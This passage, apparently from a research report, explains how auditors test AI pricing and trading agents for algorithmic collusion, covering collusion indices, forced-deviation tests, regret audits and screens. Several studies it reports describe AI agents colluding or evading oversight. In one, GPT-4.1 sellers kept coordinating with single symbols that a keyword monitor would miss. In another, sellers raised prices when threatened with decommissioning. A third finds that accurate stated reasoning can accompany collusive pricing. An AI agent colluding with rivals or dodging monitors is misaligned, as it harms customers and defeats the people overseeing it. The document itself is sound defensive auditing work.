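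Brown is right that "collusion" normally implies an agreement, but his objection doesn't affect the measured harm. A bigger problem is that the behavioural definition is too broad. Two broken programs that always bought 0.62 in the Kyle market would meet it. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, asks whether prices can stay above the competitive level even if no algorithm threatens its rivals. In response, *Clarification of ‘Algorithmic Collusion without Threats’* (2026) argues that an outcome is not collusion if all but one of the sellers are best responding to fixed demand. By that standard, the traders who buy 0.53 and 0.80 are not colluding, despite their joint index of 0.44.

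An auditor can avoid much of this dispute by reporting the index as a distance from competition and using the word "collusion" only if there is also evidence of enforcement, meaning that rivals make competing unprofitable. The low-noise learners might meet this standard, but the high-noise learners do not.

### What else can move the index

The index can be high without collusion, or misleadingly low with it. The table gives four examples, all scored against the original benchmarks of 0.71 for competition and 0.53 for a cartel:

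| What actually happens | Index by order size | Index by profit |
|---|---|---|
| Traders compete, but each unit of orders moves the price by 0.55 | 0.57 | −1.14 |
| Traders compete, but can trade only in lots of 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Traders pick orders at random from a narrow range | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Traders form a cartel, and the market maker adapts its price rule | 1.17 | 0.49 |

In the first case, the auditor has the wrong price response. Competing traders should then buy only 0.61 each. This looks like restraint, but their profits are below the supposed competitive level. When the two versions of the index disagree this much, the auditor should check the benchmarks first. The fourth case has a similar cause. A market maker that knows it faces a cartel raises the price by 0.50 per unit instead of 0.47, so the cartel earns 0.25 per trader instead of 0.265. The auditor needs to recalculate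 the cartel benchmark with the price rule the market maker would use for a cartel.

The second case shows the effect of limiting traders to a few order sizes. If they can buy only 0, 0.6 or 1.2, the best response to 0.6 is 0.6, so it is a Nash equilibrium for every trader to buy 0.6. The competitive benchmark must be the equilibrium among the permitted orders.

The third case uses the range of orders in Dou and colleagues' experiments, from slightly below the cartel order to slightly above the competitive one. Two traders choosing at random from 15 evenly spaced orders in this range would average a profit index of 0.68, not far below the 0.75 that the learners scored at low noise. The low-noise result is not just a product of this range, because the control brought the index down to zero. At high noise, where the learners have trouble telling good orders from bad ones, 0.68 is a more useful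 comparison than zero. An auditor should run random traders as a placebo and allow orders well below the cartel order and well above the competitive one.

The profit index can rise or fall while agents are still learning, so the result depends on when training stops. If training goes as Dou and colleagues describe, the low-noise learners first choose at random, then compete, and only later restrain their orders. Their index would start near 0.68, fall towards zero and then rise to about 0.75. The auditor should plot the index throughout training and also measure it for the policy the firm will deploy.

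Learning settings affect the index even after strategies have settled. At high noise, changing only the step size and how quickly experimentation fades moved the average index between about 0.1 and 0.9. The smallest step sizes gave the lowest values because a learner that averages over more results is less likely to abandon large orders after a few bad results.

With language models, the index may reflect competence. Before their main experiment, Fish and colleagues tested five models as the only seller in a market. GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three runs, while the other four models never did. Claude Instant settled on a stable but wrong price every time. An agent that can't find the best price without a competitor may also charge too much with one. Auditors should run this single-seller test first, using the same prompt and memory as in the main test. GPT-4 found the monopoly price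 in all 12 runs when it kept its notes between periods, but in only 6 of 12 when Fish and colleagues erased them.

### What a high index justifies

A high index justifies further testing, but it is not enough for a finding of collusion. The auditor should first correct the benchmarks, run the placebo and repeat the test with other seeds, prompts and learning settings. If the index remains high, the auditor should then measure each agent's deviation gain. A trader buying 0.62 in the example could raise its profit by about 3% by buying 0.75 while its rival still bought 0.62. Passing up that gain could be a mistake, or it could be sensible if the rival would respond to larger orders by trading more aggressively. The auditor can't tell which from the index, because it measures only what happens when nobody deviates.

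## Testing whether rivals punish an agent that competes

To test for enforcement, Tran and Yu make one trader in a copy of the market deviate to take the gain it has been passing up, then observe how its rival responds. They count the response as enforcement if it is more aggressive than how a rival with no punishment motive would respond, and if the deviation is unprofitable. The rule behind the response doesn't matter, so an agent that just copies its rival's last price can enforce a cartel.

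The remedy also depends on whether rivals punish an agent that competes. If they do, even an improved agent has a good reason to keep its prices high. If agents instead keep prices high because they misread their market, a firm that improves its agent will earn more by competing.

### What it takes to deter a trader

In the earlier Kyle market, each member of a two-trader cartel buys 0.53 and earns 0.265 per period. A member that switches to its best response, 0.80, earns 0.298. If the rival then returns to the competitive order of 0.71 for good, and the first trader does the same, each earns 0.236 per period. The deviation gains the first trader 0.033 once and costs it 0.029 in every later period.

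Let δ be the weight a trader gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. Staying in the cartel is at least as good as deviating if

0.265 / (1 − δ) ≥ 0.298 + 0.236 × δ / (1 − δ)

Without rounding, this holds when δ is at least 9/17, or about 0.53. Shorter punishments deter less. One period of competition costs the deviator at most 0.029, less than the gain of 0.033. Two periods deter deviation only if δ is at least 0.67. An auditor therefore needs to measure how long a response lasts as well as how strong it is.

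The rival must also be able to see the deviation. If traders observe only the total order flow, a switch from 0.53 to 0.80 adds 0.27 to a flow whose random part has a standard deviation of 1. A rival that punished every rise of that size would mostly be reacting to noise.

### Forcing a deviation

The forced deviation test takes five steps:

1. Copy the running market, with every agent's history and notes.
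2. In the copy, replace one agent's action for one period, either with its best response or with a more visible move such as a 10% price cut.
3. Let both versions continue with the same random draws and the same seeds for the models' answers.
4. Compare the rival's actions in the two versions.
5. Compare the deviator's profits over the deviation period and several later ones, giving less weight to later profits.

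Suppose two sellers both charge 1.81, and the test makes one of them charge 1.63 in the copy. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next period of the copy but 1.81 in the original, it has matched the whole cut, and its response is 1 per unit of price cut.

When one seller cuts its price, the other's most profitable price also falls, so a seller that cares only about current profit will follow part of the way. In Tran and Yu's pricing market, such a seller matches 29% to 44% of a cut, so only a larger response suggests punishment. In the Kyle market, a trader that expects larger orders from its rival does best to order less, so any clear increase in its own orders is suspicious.

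The auditor should force each agent to deviate in turn, because only one of them may be enforcing the high price. Tran and Yu paired a pricing agent that matches price cuts with one that ignores them, both charging twice their cost. The agent that ignores cuts lost about half a period's competitive profit when it undercut, while the matching agent gained 0.40 of a period's profit when it did.

### Placebos, unit changes and positive controls

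A placebo is an agent with no reason to punish, such as one that trades alone or is told to maximise only the current period's profit. Tran and Yu found that Qwen3-32B, prompted to set prices, lowered its price by 0.51 for each unit a rival cut, more than a best response would require. The same model lowered its price by 0.48 per unit when told that future profit didn't count, so protecting future profit doesn't explain what would otherwise look like mild punishment.

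Changing the units of the market can reveal an agent that follows a fixed rule. In the Kyle market, depth is the amount of noise trading relative to the variation in the asset's value. If depth doubles, each order moves the price half as far, and both the competitive order and the cartel's order double. Any equilibrium, collusive or not, therefore keeps the same collusion index. A pair of traders that ignores depth does not. If each orders b per unit of undervaluation at depth s, and the price response is set at its competitive level,

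index by order size = 4 × (1 − √2 × b / s)

For two traders that always order 0.6:

| Depth | Competitive order | Cartel order | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.27 | −2.8 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.06 | 2.3 |

The same behaviour looks highly competitive in a thin market and more restrained than a cartel in a deep one. Two prompted Qwen3-8B traders showed this pattern, ordering 0.80, 0.91 and 0.93 at these depths while their index rose from −5.1 to −1.2 and then to 1.4. A smaller model that Tran and Yu trained in self-play at depth 2 learned to order exactly the value in its prompt. It earned 1.15 times the competitive profit, about as much as a cartel would, but it placed the same orders when it traded alone.

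A steady index does not prove that an agent is following a strategy. GPT-5.4-nano, with reasoning switched on, had an index of 1.2 at depth 0.5 and 1.4 at depth 2, but a test with a third trader suggested that it halves its order whenever it has any rivals. At depth 2, it ordered 1.88 alone, 0.92 with one rival and 0.91 with two, although the competitive order falls from 1.41 to 1.15 when the second rival joins. Its rivals never responded to a deviation.

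In pricing, the equivalent test multiplies costs, prices and customers' valuations by ten. The self-play pricing agent described earlier, which charges its cost plus 0.50, still added about 0.50 when the competitive markup was 4.73. Its profit fell to 11% of the competitive level.

Positive controls show whether the test can detect punishment. Tran and Yu told Qwen3-8B traders to keep to an agreed order and to trade harder for a while if the other trader exceeded it. When the traders could see each other's orders, the measured response was 0.34 per unit of undervaluation. When they could see only the total order flow, noise repeatedly triggered punishment when no one had deviated, and the response to a real deviation was 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. Failing to find punishment therefore means little in a market where traders can't see one another's orders.

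### Q-learners in pricing and trading

When Tran and Yu forced one pricing Q-learner to cut its price, its rival responded in the next period with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the learner that cut first lost money. This behavior meets both parts of the definition of enforcement.

Trading Q-learners did not punish a rival that competed, despite a collusion index of 0.86. When one learner deviated, its rivals' orders stayed the same, and the deviator gained 23% of a period's competitive profit. Learners that maximized only current profit restrained their orders even more, with an index of 1.24, although later punishment could not deter them. The restraint disappeared when learners updated their estimates for every order they could have placed, instead of only the one they did place. Dou and colleagues call this mechanism artificial stupidity, in which learners abandon large orders after a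 few unlucky results.

Dou and colleagues attribute restraint at low noise to real trigger strategies, and Tran and Yu found partial support for this. In the low-noise market, rivals traded harder after a deviation in all five sets of runs, and significantly so in three. But the response was too weak to make the deviation unprofitable. It still gained about 1% of a period's competitive profit. Because that gain is so small, a slightly stronger response might have deterred the deviation, and the evidence for enforcement at low noise remains unsettled.

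### Language models trained against different rivals

Tran and Yu also paired each of the Qwen3-0.6B pricing agents described earlier with a copy of itself. One had trained in self-play and one against tit-for-tat, the rival that copied its last price. The third had trained against a scripted cheater, which charged the monopoly price but undercut it by 10–25% in about half the periods. The cheater stopped for ten periods if the agent answered with a price war, defined as a price at least 0.1 below both the competitive price and the cheater's own. The table shows the first run of each, with profits and gains as multiples of one period's competitive profit:

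| Trained against | Price index | Profit | Rival's response to a 10% cut | Deviator's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of itself | 0.06 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.17 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| Cheater | 1.16 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

The pairs trained against tit-for-tat and against the cheater charge the same prices and earn almost the same profits, but only the pair trained against the cheater punishes price cuts. The agent trained against tit-for-tat learned to avoid cuts that trigger retaliation. It didn't learn to retaliate, because tit-for-tat never cut prices first during training. In the self-play pair, undercutting loses money even though the rival doesn't respond, because prices are already close to competitive. The definition therefore needs to require both that undercutting loses money and that rivals respond to it.

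The agent trained against the cheater learned to match its price cuts because matching was immediately profitable. It didn't learn to start a price war, although responding to every cheat with one would have earned about 5% more than the best alternative. A price war costs money at first, and the agent tried one only 5 to 23 times per run in roughly 40,000 responses to a cheat. The agent learned matching as a way to profit from a cheater, and matching enforced high prices only when two copies of the agent competed with each other. This is a realistic danger if competing firms buy the same agent.

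The enforcement was weak and unreliable. In four of nine training runs, a 10% cut lost money against a copy, though only narrowly in two of them. In three others, the copies fully matched the cut and it still paid. In the remaining two, the copies pushed each other's prices down to cost or below. Even in the first run, cuts of 2% and 5% paid. The pair's price of 2.00 was above the monopoly price of about 1.92, so a small cut could raise profits even when the rival matched it. A 20% cut lost more than a full period's competitive profit.

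Whether a cut pays can also depend on where the auditor stops counting. Two agents that copy each other's last price may pass a cut back and forth, so that each is the cheaper seller every other period. For these pairs, the deviator gains 0.395 when it is cheaper and loses 0.434 when its rival is. With δ = 0.95, the running total is:

| Periods counted | Deviator's total gain |
|---|---|
| 9 | +0.20 |
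| 10 | −0.07 |
| Endless | −0.18 |

If the test covers an odd number of periods, the deviator is ahead in both the first and the last. The auditor should therefore plot the running total over many periods and check that the verdict doesn't depend on which period the test ends in.

Tran and Yu also forced the price war into training by replacing one in ten of the agent's answers to a cheat with a war and crediting the agent as if it had chosen the war. All four agents learned to wage wars, but three did so mainly in situations like those in their training. The first agent's copies started a war after a cut from the monopoly price, where the cheater's cuts began in training, but only matched the same cut from twice their cost, where the pair settled. The third agent's copies waged war after a 20% cut in period 3 but not in period 51, because its prompt showed the period number and its training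 sessions had lasted only 16 periods. An auditor should therefore force deviations early and late, and from several prices, including ones that were rare in training.

### Prompted language models

Prompted traders showed almost no sign of punishment. Of Tran and Yu's 140 trading tests on models without instructions to punish, two found a significant response, and about three would do so by chance. The informative tests are the 24 with visible orders, and none of them found punishment. The typical test in this group could have detected a response of 0.06 after a best-response deviation, far below the 0.34 of traders told to punish. However, most of these traders earned no more than the competitive profit, so they had no cartel to defend, and the result is only weak evidence about what they would do if they had one.

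Of nine prompted models that set prices, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival for cutting its price. It matched a 10% cut in full, lowering its own price by 1.01 for each unit of the rival's cut, whereas a best response would have lowered it by 0.37. But it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level.

A placebo test on one of those two sessions gives the best evidence that GPT-5.2's response was strategic. Tran and Yu rebuilt the session with the same prices, history and notes, including a written plan to match cuts, and changed only the objective, removing future profit from it. The response fell from a full match to 0.40, about what a best response would be. The test covered only four forced cuts in one session, which was chosen because its prices were high. Many other models wrote about price wars but did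 not engage in them.

An auditor who measured only the deviator's profit would have missed this difference. The price cut reduced that profit by about as much against the placebo as against the punishing version, because the deviator's own later prices changed too. To isolate the rival's effect, an auditor could add a third copy in which the deviator, after the cut, returns to exactly the prices it charged in the original.

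### The dispute over Q-learners' price wars

Economists disagree about whether pricing Q-learners punish a rival that competes, though Tran and Yu treat it as known that they do. The forced price cut comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. When they made one Q-learner undercut for a single period, its rival cut its price too, and both then climbed back to high prices, typically within five to seven periods. They interpreted this as punishment followed by a return to cooperation.

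Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) later used the test in *Algorithmic collusion* to separate genuine collusion from "spurious" collusion, in which algorithms charge high prices because they overlook chances to earn more. Sellers in this market had a cost of 1, and customers would pay up to 2. Learners with no memory of past prices can't punish anyone, yet they settled on prices well above cost if their initial estimates were too optimistic. If they started with neutral estimates and experimented at random, they charged about 1.07, the lowest permitted price above cost. Learners that experimented at random and remembered the last prices kept prices high only when they gave enough weight to future profit. Those learners responded to forced price cuts, while the memoryless learners with optimistic estimates didn't. This is good evidence that the test doesn't flag every high price.

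Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price rises also set off price wars. Tran and Yu confirmed this, finding that the rival cut its price by 1.27 per unit after a cut and by 1.26 per unit after a rise. A human cartel would have little reason to punish a member for charging more. Calvano and colleagues had already replied to an earlier version of the finding that textbook trigger strategies also punish rises, although they admitted they were puzzled that algorithms learn to do so. Their reply is sound on the narrow point that a seller that undercuts still loses money, even if other price changes would also have started a war. But the behaviour looks more like a reaction to anything unfamiliar than a threat aimed at undercutting.

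*Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) objects that strategies with no collusive purpose can produce the same price pattern. It reduces the market to two prices, competitive and monopoly, which leaves 256 possible pairs of strategies, few enough to check them all. In its simulations, 41% of runs ended with both learners keeping prices high through a strategy that punishes a defection and then forgives it, and 2.4% with one that never forgives. About 53% ended in pairs that were not equilibria, so at least one learner could have gained by changing its strategy. The version published in 2026 adds that Q-learners find collusive equilibria only on timescales too long to matter to a firm.

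With 15 prices, the number of strategy pairs has 530 digits, so checking them all is impossible. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, instead froze 1,024 trained pairs and calculated each learner's best plan against its actual partner. They confirmed that a one-period undercut lost money in 92% of pairs. But the best plan, which could deviate repeatedly and account for the partner's reactions, beat the learner's existing strategy by 17.5% on average. Both learners were already playing a best response in only one pair. The average gain was smaller, 10.4%, in five pairs trained until their strategies stopped changing, as in the original experiment.

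The recovery of prices after a forced cut is weak evidence that the learners are deliberately returning to cooperation. Each frozen learner sets its price from both prices in the previous period. With 15 possible prices, there are only 225 combinations, so the market must eventually settle on fixed prices or a repeating cycle. In 89% of pairs, all 225 starting points led to the same final prices or cycle, so prices would have recovered from any disturbance. Even pairs of randomly filled tables returned to their earlier price in 70% of trials. These results are weaker evidence against punishment, because they don't explain the rival's initial cut or the deviator's loss.

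Another test switched learning off and paired each learner with one from a different run instead of the partner it had trained with. The average price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Calvano and colleagues had earlier re-paired learners but let them keep learning. In that test, the profit index fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. An auditor who tests only agents that trained together can't tell whether a firm's agent will keep prices high against a competitor's agent.

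*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) still attributes Q-learners' high prices to punishment, and proposes detecting and dismantling it. If Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right that prices stay high because learners never try the deviations that would be profitable, removing the punishment may not be enough to lower them.

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) studied a different learning algorithm and found that it punished more consistently than Q-learners. Punishment emerged in every run the study retained, but those runs had reached equilibrium, where punishment would be expected. In some runs, the punishment was too weak to deter the deviation tested.

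Much of the disagreement is about which deviations a punishment must deter. Pricing Q-learners make a brief undercut unprofitable, which satisfies Tran and Yu's definition. The economic theory of cartels requires them to deter a competitor that plans ahead, and they don't. An audit report should list the deviations the auditor tested and the largest gain found from deviating. For Q-learners with small tables, the auditor can calculate the largest possible gain exactly. For other agents, the auditor can freeze the rival and train a new agent to earn as much as possible against it, as in the tests of truthfulness.

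### What a forced deviation can miss

An agent might tolerate one period of undercutting and retaliate only if it continues. Such an agent would pass a one-period test, so the auditor should also force deviations that last several periods. Some agents may respond only to large deviations, so Tran and Yu used a conspicuous move as well as the best response.

High prices may also be stable even if the rival doesn't react. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) showed that algorithms can learn reward-punishment schemes that don't depend on the rival's actions. An agent that cuts its price then punishes itself, so the deviation is unprofitable even though the rival doesn't respond. Comparing the deviator's own later actions in the two versions of the market would reveal this.

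The evidence on trained language models comes from models of at most four billion parameters, each trained on about 100,000 periods of play. Larger models trained for longer might learn to punish a competing rival with a price war. Untrained models of up to 32 billion parameters tried this no more often than the small ones, so size alone may not be enough. In any case, a firm's own agent needs its own test.

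The method also requires the auditor to copy the market with the agents' memories intact, which can't be done on a live exchange. An auditor of a live exchange must instead build a sandbox replica, or force deviations in some of a set of similar markets and compare them with the rest. Those markets won't share random draws, so the auditor needs many more deviations to detect the same response.

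## Auditing from trading records, messages and stated reasoning

An auditor who can't run an agent has to work from its orders and prices, its messages to other agents, and any reasoning the firm has stored. These records can show how much profit the agent passed up, which a regret audit measures, but they can't replace a forced deviation test.

### The regret audit

In 2024, Hartline and colleagues proposed an audit that estimates a seller's calibrated regret, which is the extra profit the seller could have made by consistently replacing each price it used with a better one. The seller passes if its calibrated regret is low.

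Take the earlier market in which two sellers have unit costs of 0.1 and 0.2. The table shows what Seller 1, whose cost is 0.1, earns per 1,000 customers:

| Seller 1's price | Profit if Seller 2 charges 0.55 | Profit if Seller 2 charges 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 157.1 | 171.1 |
| 0.50 | 159.5 | 175.5 |
| 0.55 | 156.9 | 174.9 |
| 0.60 | 150.0 | 169.4 |
| 0.65 | 139.6 | 158.8 |

When the sellers compete, they charge 0.50 and 0.55, and Seller 1 has no regret because 0.50 is its best price in the first column. In simulations that Hartline and colleagues published in 2025, most pairs of Q-learners ended up charging 0.60 and 0.65. Seller 1 then earns 169.4, more than under competition, but it could earn 175.5 by charging 0.50, so its calibrated regret is 6.1 per 1,000 customers, or about 0.006 per customer.

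An auditor with records doesn't have this table and has to estimate it. The 2024 audit takes six steps:

1. For every round, collect the price posted, the quantity sold and the probability with which the algorithm chose each price.
2. Estimate how much would have sold at each price. Divide each sale at that price by the probability of choosing it, count rounds at other prices as zero, and average over all rounds.
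3. For each price the seller used, find the replacement that would have added the most profit, and add up these gains.
4. Repeat step 3 for every cost in a plausible range, and keep the lowest total.
5. Add an allowance for sampling error.
6. Pass the seller if the result is no more than twice the chosen regret limit.

Suppose each round has one customer, Seller 2 charges 0.65, and Seller 1 charges 0.50 in 5% of rounds. In 1,000 rounds, Seller 1 will charge 0.50 about 50 times and make about 22 sales at that price. Each of these sales counts as 1/0.05, or 20, to make up for the rounds in which Seller 1 charged something else. This gives an estimate of 440 sales per 1,000 customers at 0.50, compared with the true figure of 439.

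Step 4 gives the seller the benefit of the doubt by assuming the cost at which its prices make the most sense. Costs can still be misstated, and the audit is only as reliable as the range of costs it allows.

With enough data, there is a high probability that a seller whose true regret is within the limit passes and that one whose regret is at least twice the limit, even at the most favourable cost, fails. A seller between the two may pass or fail. The result applies only to the recorded run, so a program that tossed a coin at the start to decide whether to collude would pass if it competed in that run.

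### How much data the audit needs

The number of rounds that guarantees these results is

T = 2 ln(2k²/α) × (kP/r)² × (1/π + 1)²

where k is the number of permitted prices, P the highest of them, r the regret limit, α the accepted chance of error, and π the lowest probability with which the seller chooses any price. An algorithm that never experiments can meet the last requirement by picking a price at random in some rounds.

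To catch a regret of 0.006 in the example, the auditor needs a limit of 0.003. With the five prices in the table and a 5% chance of error, the audit needs:

| Share of rounds with a random price | Lowest probability of any price | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5% | 7 billion |
| 5% | 1% | 170 billion |
| 1% | 0.2% | 4 trillion |

Choosing prices at random in a quarter of rounds would cost a competitive Seller 1 only about 1% of its profit. But even an agent that set 1,000 prices a second would take 12 weeks to produce seven billion rounds. Hartline and colleagues recommend the method for high-frequency online markets and say that reducing the data it needs is still an open problem. Their 2025 simulation lasted a million rounds and compared estimated regret directly with a limit. By their own formula, the allowance for sampling error would have been over 100, while a seller earned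 less than 0.2 per round, so no seller could have passed the formal test.

The requirement is this high because the guarantee must hold however rivals and customers behave. If Seller 2's price and customers' demand stay constant, and Seller 1 chooses 0.50 in 5% of rounds, about 200,000 rounds are enough to detect the difference between Seller 1's average profits at 0.50 and 0.60 at three standard errors. This simpler comparison is the only practical one for most audits, and auditors should report that it assumes a stable market.

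### Prices the seller never tried

The 2024 method can't audit a seller that never tries some prices, perhaps because it prefers 2.99 to 3.00. The 2025 refinement by Hartline and colleagues handles these gaps by assuming the highest regret consistent with the data. Since raising a price can't increase sales, the auditor assumes an untried price would have sold as much as the next lower price the seller did try. If the seller tried no lower price, the auditor assumes every customer would have bought. The remaining steps are the same.

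Suppose Seller 1 competes at 0.50 but never tries 0.55. It sells to 39.9% of customers, so the auditor assumes that it would also have sold to 39.9% at 0.55 and earned 179.4 per 1,000 customers. It would actually have earned 156.9. Seller 1's measured regret is therefore about 0.020, and it fails the audit even though its price is the best available. But it doesn't need to try any price up to 0.25 if the auditor knows its cost is 0.1, because even selling to everyone at 0.25 would earn only 150. The refinement helps sellers that skip prices that clearly earn less, but not those that skip prices just above their usual one.

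Missing data causes these failures. Hartline and colleagues prove that no audit can be more lenient and still reliably fail sellers with high regret. They also show that an auditor who lacks the algorithm's probabilities can estimate them from how often each price appears in a window of time, provided the algorithm changes slowly. Auditors can't yet test that condition from records alone, so they have to check the algorithm's settings.

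### Why low ordinary regret is not enough

The earlier example of a seller with zero ordinary regret and high calibrated regret depended on the seller knowing which rounds were good. The 2025 paper shows that the problem remains when neither seller has special information about customers. One seller can steer a mean-based learner, which favours the prices with the best average record, into charging high prices in a fixed share of rounds. Both sellers then earn more than in any competitive equilibrium, yet their ordinary regret shrinks to zero.

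Testing calibrated regret would expose this scheme, but only if the auditor tests both sellers. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found that a rival can steer a seller with vanishing calibrated regret into charging high prices. That seller would pass the audit even though its rival would fail. More generally, an auditor can't detect dependence between agents from one agent's records alone.

*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) proves that two learners with low ordinary regret can reach arbitrarily high prices in a market where customers must buy from one of them. It also identifies a large class of learners that can't collude with each other.

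### Learners that avoid dominated prices

A price is dominated if some other price earns more whatever the rival charges. In the standard pricing market used by Calvano et al. and Fish et al., the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. Suppose sellers can charge up to 2.20. The best response to 2.20 is 1.74, and the best response to any lower price is lower still, so every price above 1.74 is dominated. Once neither seller charges more than 1.74, the same argument rules out everything above 1.59, then 1.52, then 1.49, and so on down to 1.47. It also rules out low prices, working upward from the lowest.

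Nisan and Zerah call a learner domination-avoiding if it almost never uses an action that some other action has beaten in nearly every past round. Two such learners first stop using the highest prices, which makes the next highest prices unprofitable, and the process repeats. The proof shows that the share of rounds with both prices within two price steps of the competitive price approaches 100%.

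The class includes mean-based learners, learners with vanishing calibrated regret, and multiplicative weights with a decreasing learning rate. It also includes learners that keep a separate strategy for each of a limited number of situations, so remembering past prices does not by itself make collusion possible.

The pricing result assumes two sellers with the same costs and equally attractive products, and customers who respond smoothly to prices as they do in the standard market. The sellers choose from a fixed, finite list of prices that extends to both sides of the competitive one. The result describes the long run but does not specify how many rounds that takes. Most importantly, both sellers must be domination-avoiding. Mean-based learners meet this condition, but the steering example shows that a different kind of rival can still lead a mean-based learner to high prices.

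The Q-learners in Calvano and colleagues' experiments fall outside the class because they value future profit. They can learn to avoid a price cut that would raise profit now but lead to a price war later. Nisan and Zerah expect that, for the same reason, the result won't apply to other sufficiently clever agents. An auditor can therefore rely on the proof only after confirming which algorithm each seller uses, and the proof doesn't cover a language model that plans ahead.

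### Screens that compare bidders

Competition authorities also look for cartels by comparing bidders with one another. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) describe screens that flag unusually similar prices, bidders that take turns winning, sudden changes in bidding, or suppliers that hold back capacity together. Machine-learning classifiers can combine several of these signs. They cite Huber and colleagues, who found that classifiers trained on cases from one country can work well in others. Authorities use the flags to choose which cases to investigate further.

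All these patterns can have innocent causes. Bidders with similar costs submit similar bids, and copies of the same language model may do so too. Contractors may win in turn because each is busy with the job it has just won. Prices can rise together because demand rises, as in Hartline and colleagues' example of hotels in a business district, which all face higher demand on weekdays.

Even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms when cartels are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 markets contain a cartel, and a screen flags 80% of cartels and 5% of competitive markets. It flags 16 cartels and 49 competitive markets, so about three out of four flags are false. Testing different groups of bidders within a market for a cartel adds more false alarms. Ten bidders form 120 different groups of three, so a screen with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag six groups on average even if all ten bidders were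 competing. Before relying on a screen, an auditor should measure its false-alarm rate in markets that are known to be competitive and have the same kind of agents.

Tran and Yu found that a screen for punishment used on language models gave both false positives and false negatives. Fish and colleagues had used it to measure how far each seller's price followed its rival's previous price, and read a positive link as a sign of punishment. Under the prompt that stressed profitability, GPT-4's price moved by 0.10 for each one-unit change in its rival's previous price. Tran and Yu got 0.21 from gpt-oss-20b when they told it to maximise only current profit, which gave it no reason to punish. A seller that simply chose its best response would have followed by 0.43. The screen also missed real enforcement in the pair of trained agents that matched price cuts. Both agents almost always charged the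 same price, so there were almost no price changes to analyse.

### Messages between agents

Messages can be direct evidence of an attempt to collude. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five sellers and five buyers traded metal for 30 rounds. Each could trade one lot per round. A lot cost a seller 80 and was worth 100 to a buyer. In one condition, each seller could send a message to all the other sellers every round. The prompt didn't suggest using these messages to collude.

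In the main experiments, all the sellers were GPT-4.1 agents. The last column below is a rough estimate obtained by dividing the sellers' total profit by their average profit per lot:

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Lots traded, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 87.71 | 613 | about 80 |
| Messages | 90.52 | 451 | about 43 |
| Messages and oversight | 86.24 | 365 | about 58 |
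| Messages and urgency | 96.26 | 378 | about 23 |
| Messages, oversight and urgency | 96.16 | 450 | about 28 |

Sellers who could send messages asked for higher and increasingly similar prices, and a language model scored their private reasoning as showing more intent to coordinate. The evidence that messages raised actual trade prices is weak, because there were only ten sessions per condition and the confidence intervals overlap. The profit intervals overlap too, but the averages suggest that sellers who held out together for higher prices lost so many trades that they earned less. Buyers also lost those trades, which an audit of prices alone would miss.

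Agrawal and colleagues treat 90 as the competitive price, but with equal numbers of identical buyers and sellers, supply equals demand at any price between 80 and 100. At a price of 96, sellers got most of the gains from each trade, but they could have achieved that by bargaining hard individually.

Under oversight, sellers knew that an overseer was checking their messages for collusion. If the overseer gave the highest suspicion score, the market limited all sellers' messages to five characters. Trade prices fell, but some sellers kept trying to coordinate with single symbols that a keyword search would not catch, such as a downward arrow that could mean "lower your price".

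Agrawal and colleagues created urgency with a note in which the chief executive threatened to decommission sellers that didn't keep healthy profit margins. Prices rose to about 96 with or without oversight. They conclude that sellers put responding to profit pressure ahead of avoiding detection. Their data also fit the simpler explanation that each seller had its own reason to refuse low offers, because the note said management was scoring sellers on their average trade price.

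A proposal to coordinate doesn't show that the agents carried it out. When Tran and Yu let Qwen3-8B traders send one message per period, 79–84% of messages proposed acting together. None contained a threat, and no trader responded when another deviated. If the firm's messaging system was sometimes unavailable, an auditor can compare prices with and without it under similar market conditions. A price gap that disappears whenever the messaging system is down is much stronger evidence of coordination than the messages are.

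### Stated reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and a firm may offer this text as evidence that its agent behaved properly. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested whether such text reveals collusion. Nine models set prices for 300 rounds in the standard pricing market with two sellers, and eight of them also did so with three sellers.

For two sellers, another language model extracted claims about cause and effect from the reasoning, such as "my rival's price affects mine". Statistical tests then checked whether past changes in one quantity helped predict another. A score from 0 to 1 measured how well the claims matched the results. For three sellers, a simpler score compared which rivals each seller mentioned with whose past prices helped predict its own. These are the results for the four models that earned more than the competitive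 profit:

| Model | Profit index, two sellers | Profit index, three sellers | Match score, two sellers | Match score, three sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.30 |

GPT-5 had the best match scores but still earned well above the competitive profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned the most, and its two-seller match score was among the lowest of the nine models. Across the nine, Lee and Park found no significant relationship between this score and the profit index. An accurate account of what drives an agent's prices is therefore no evidence that those prices are competitive.

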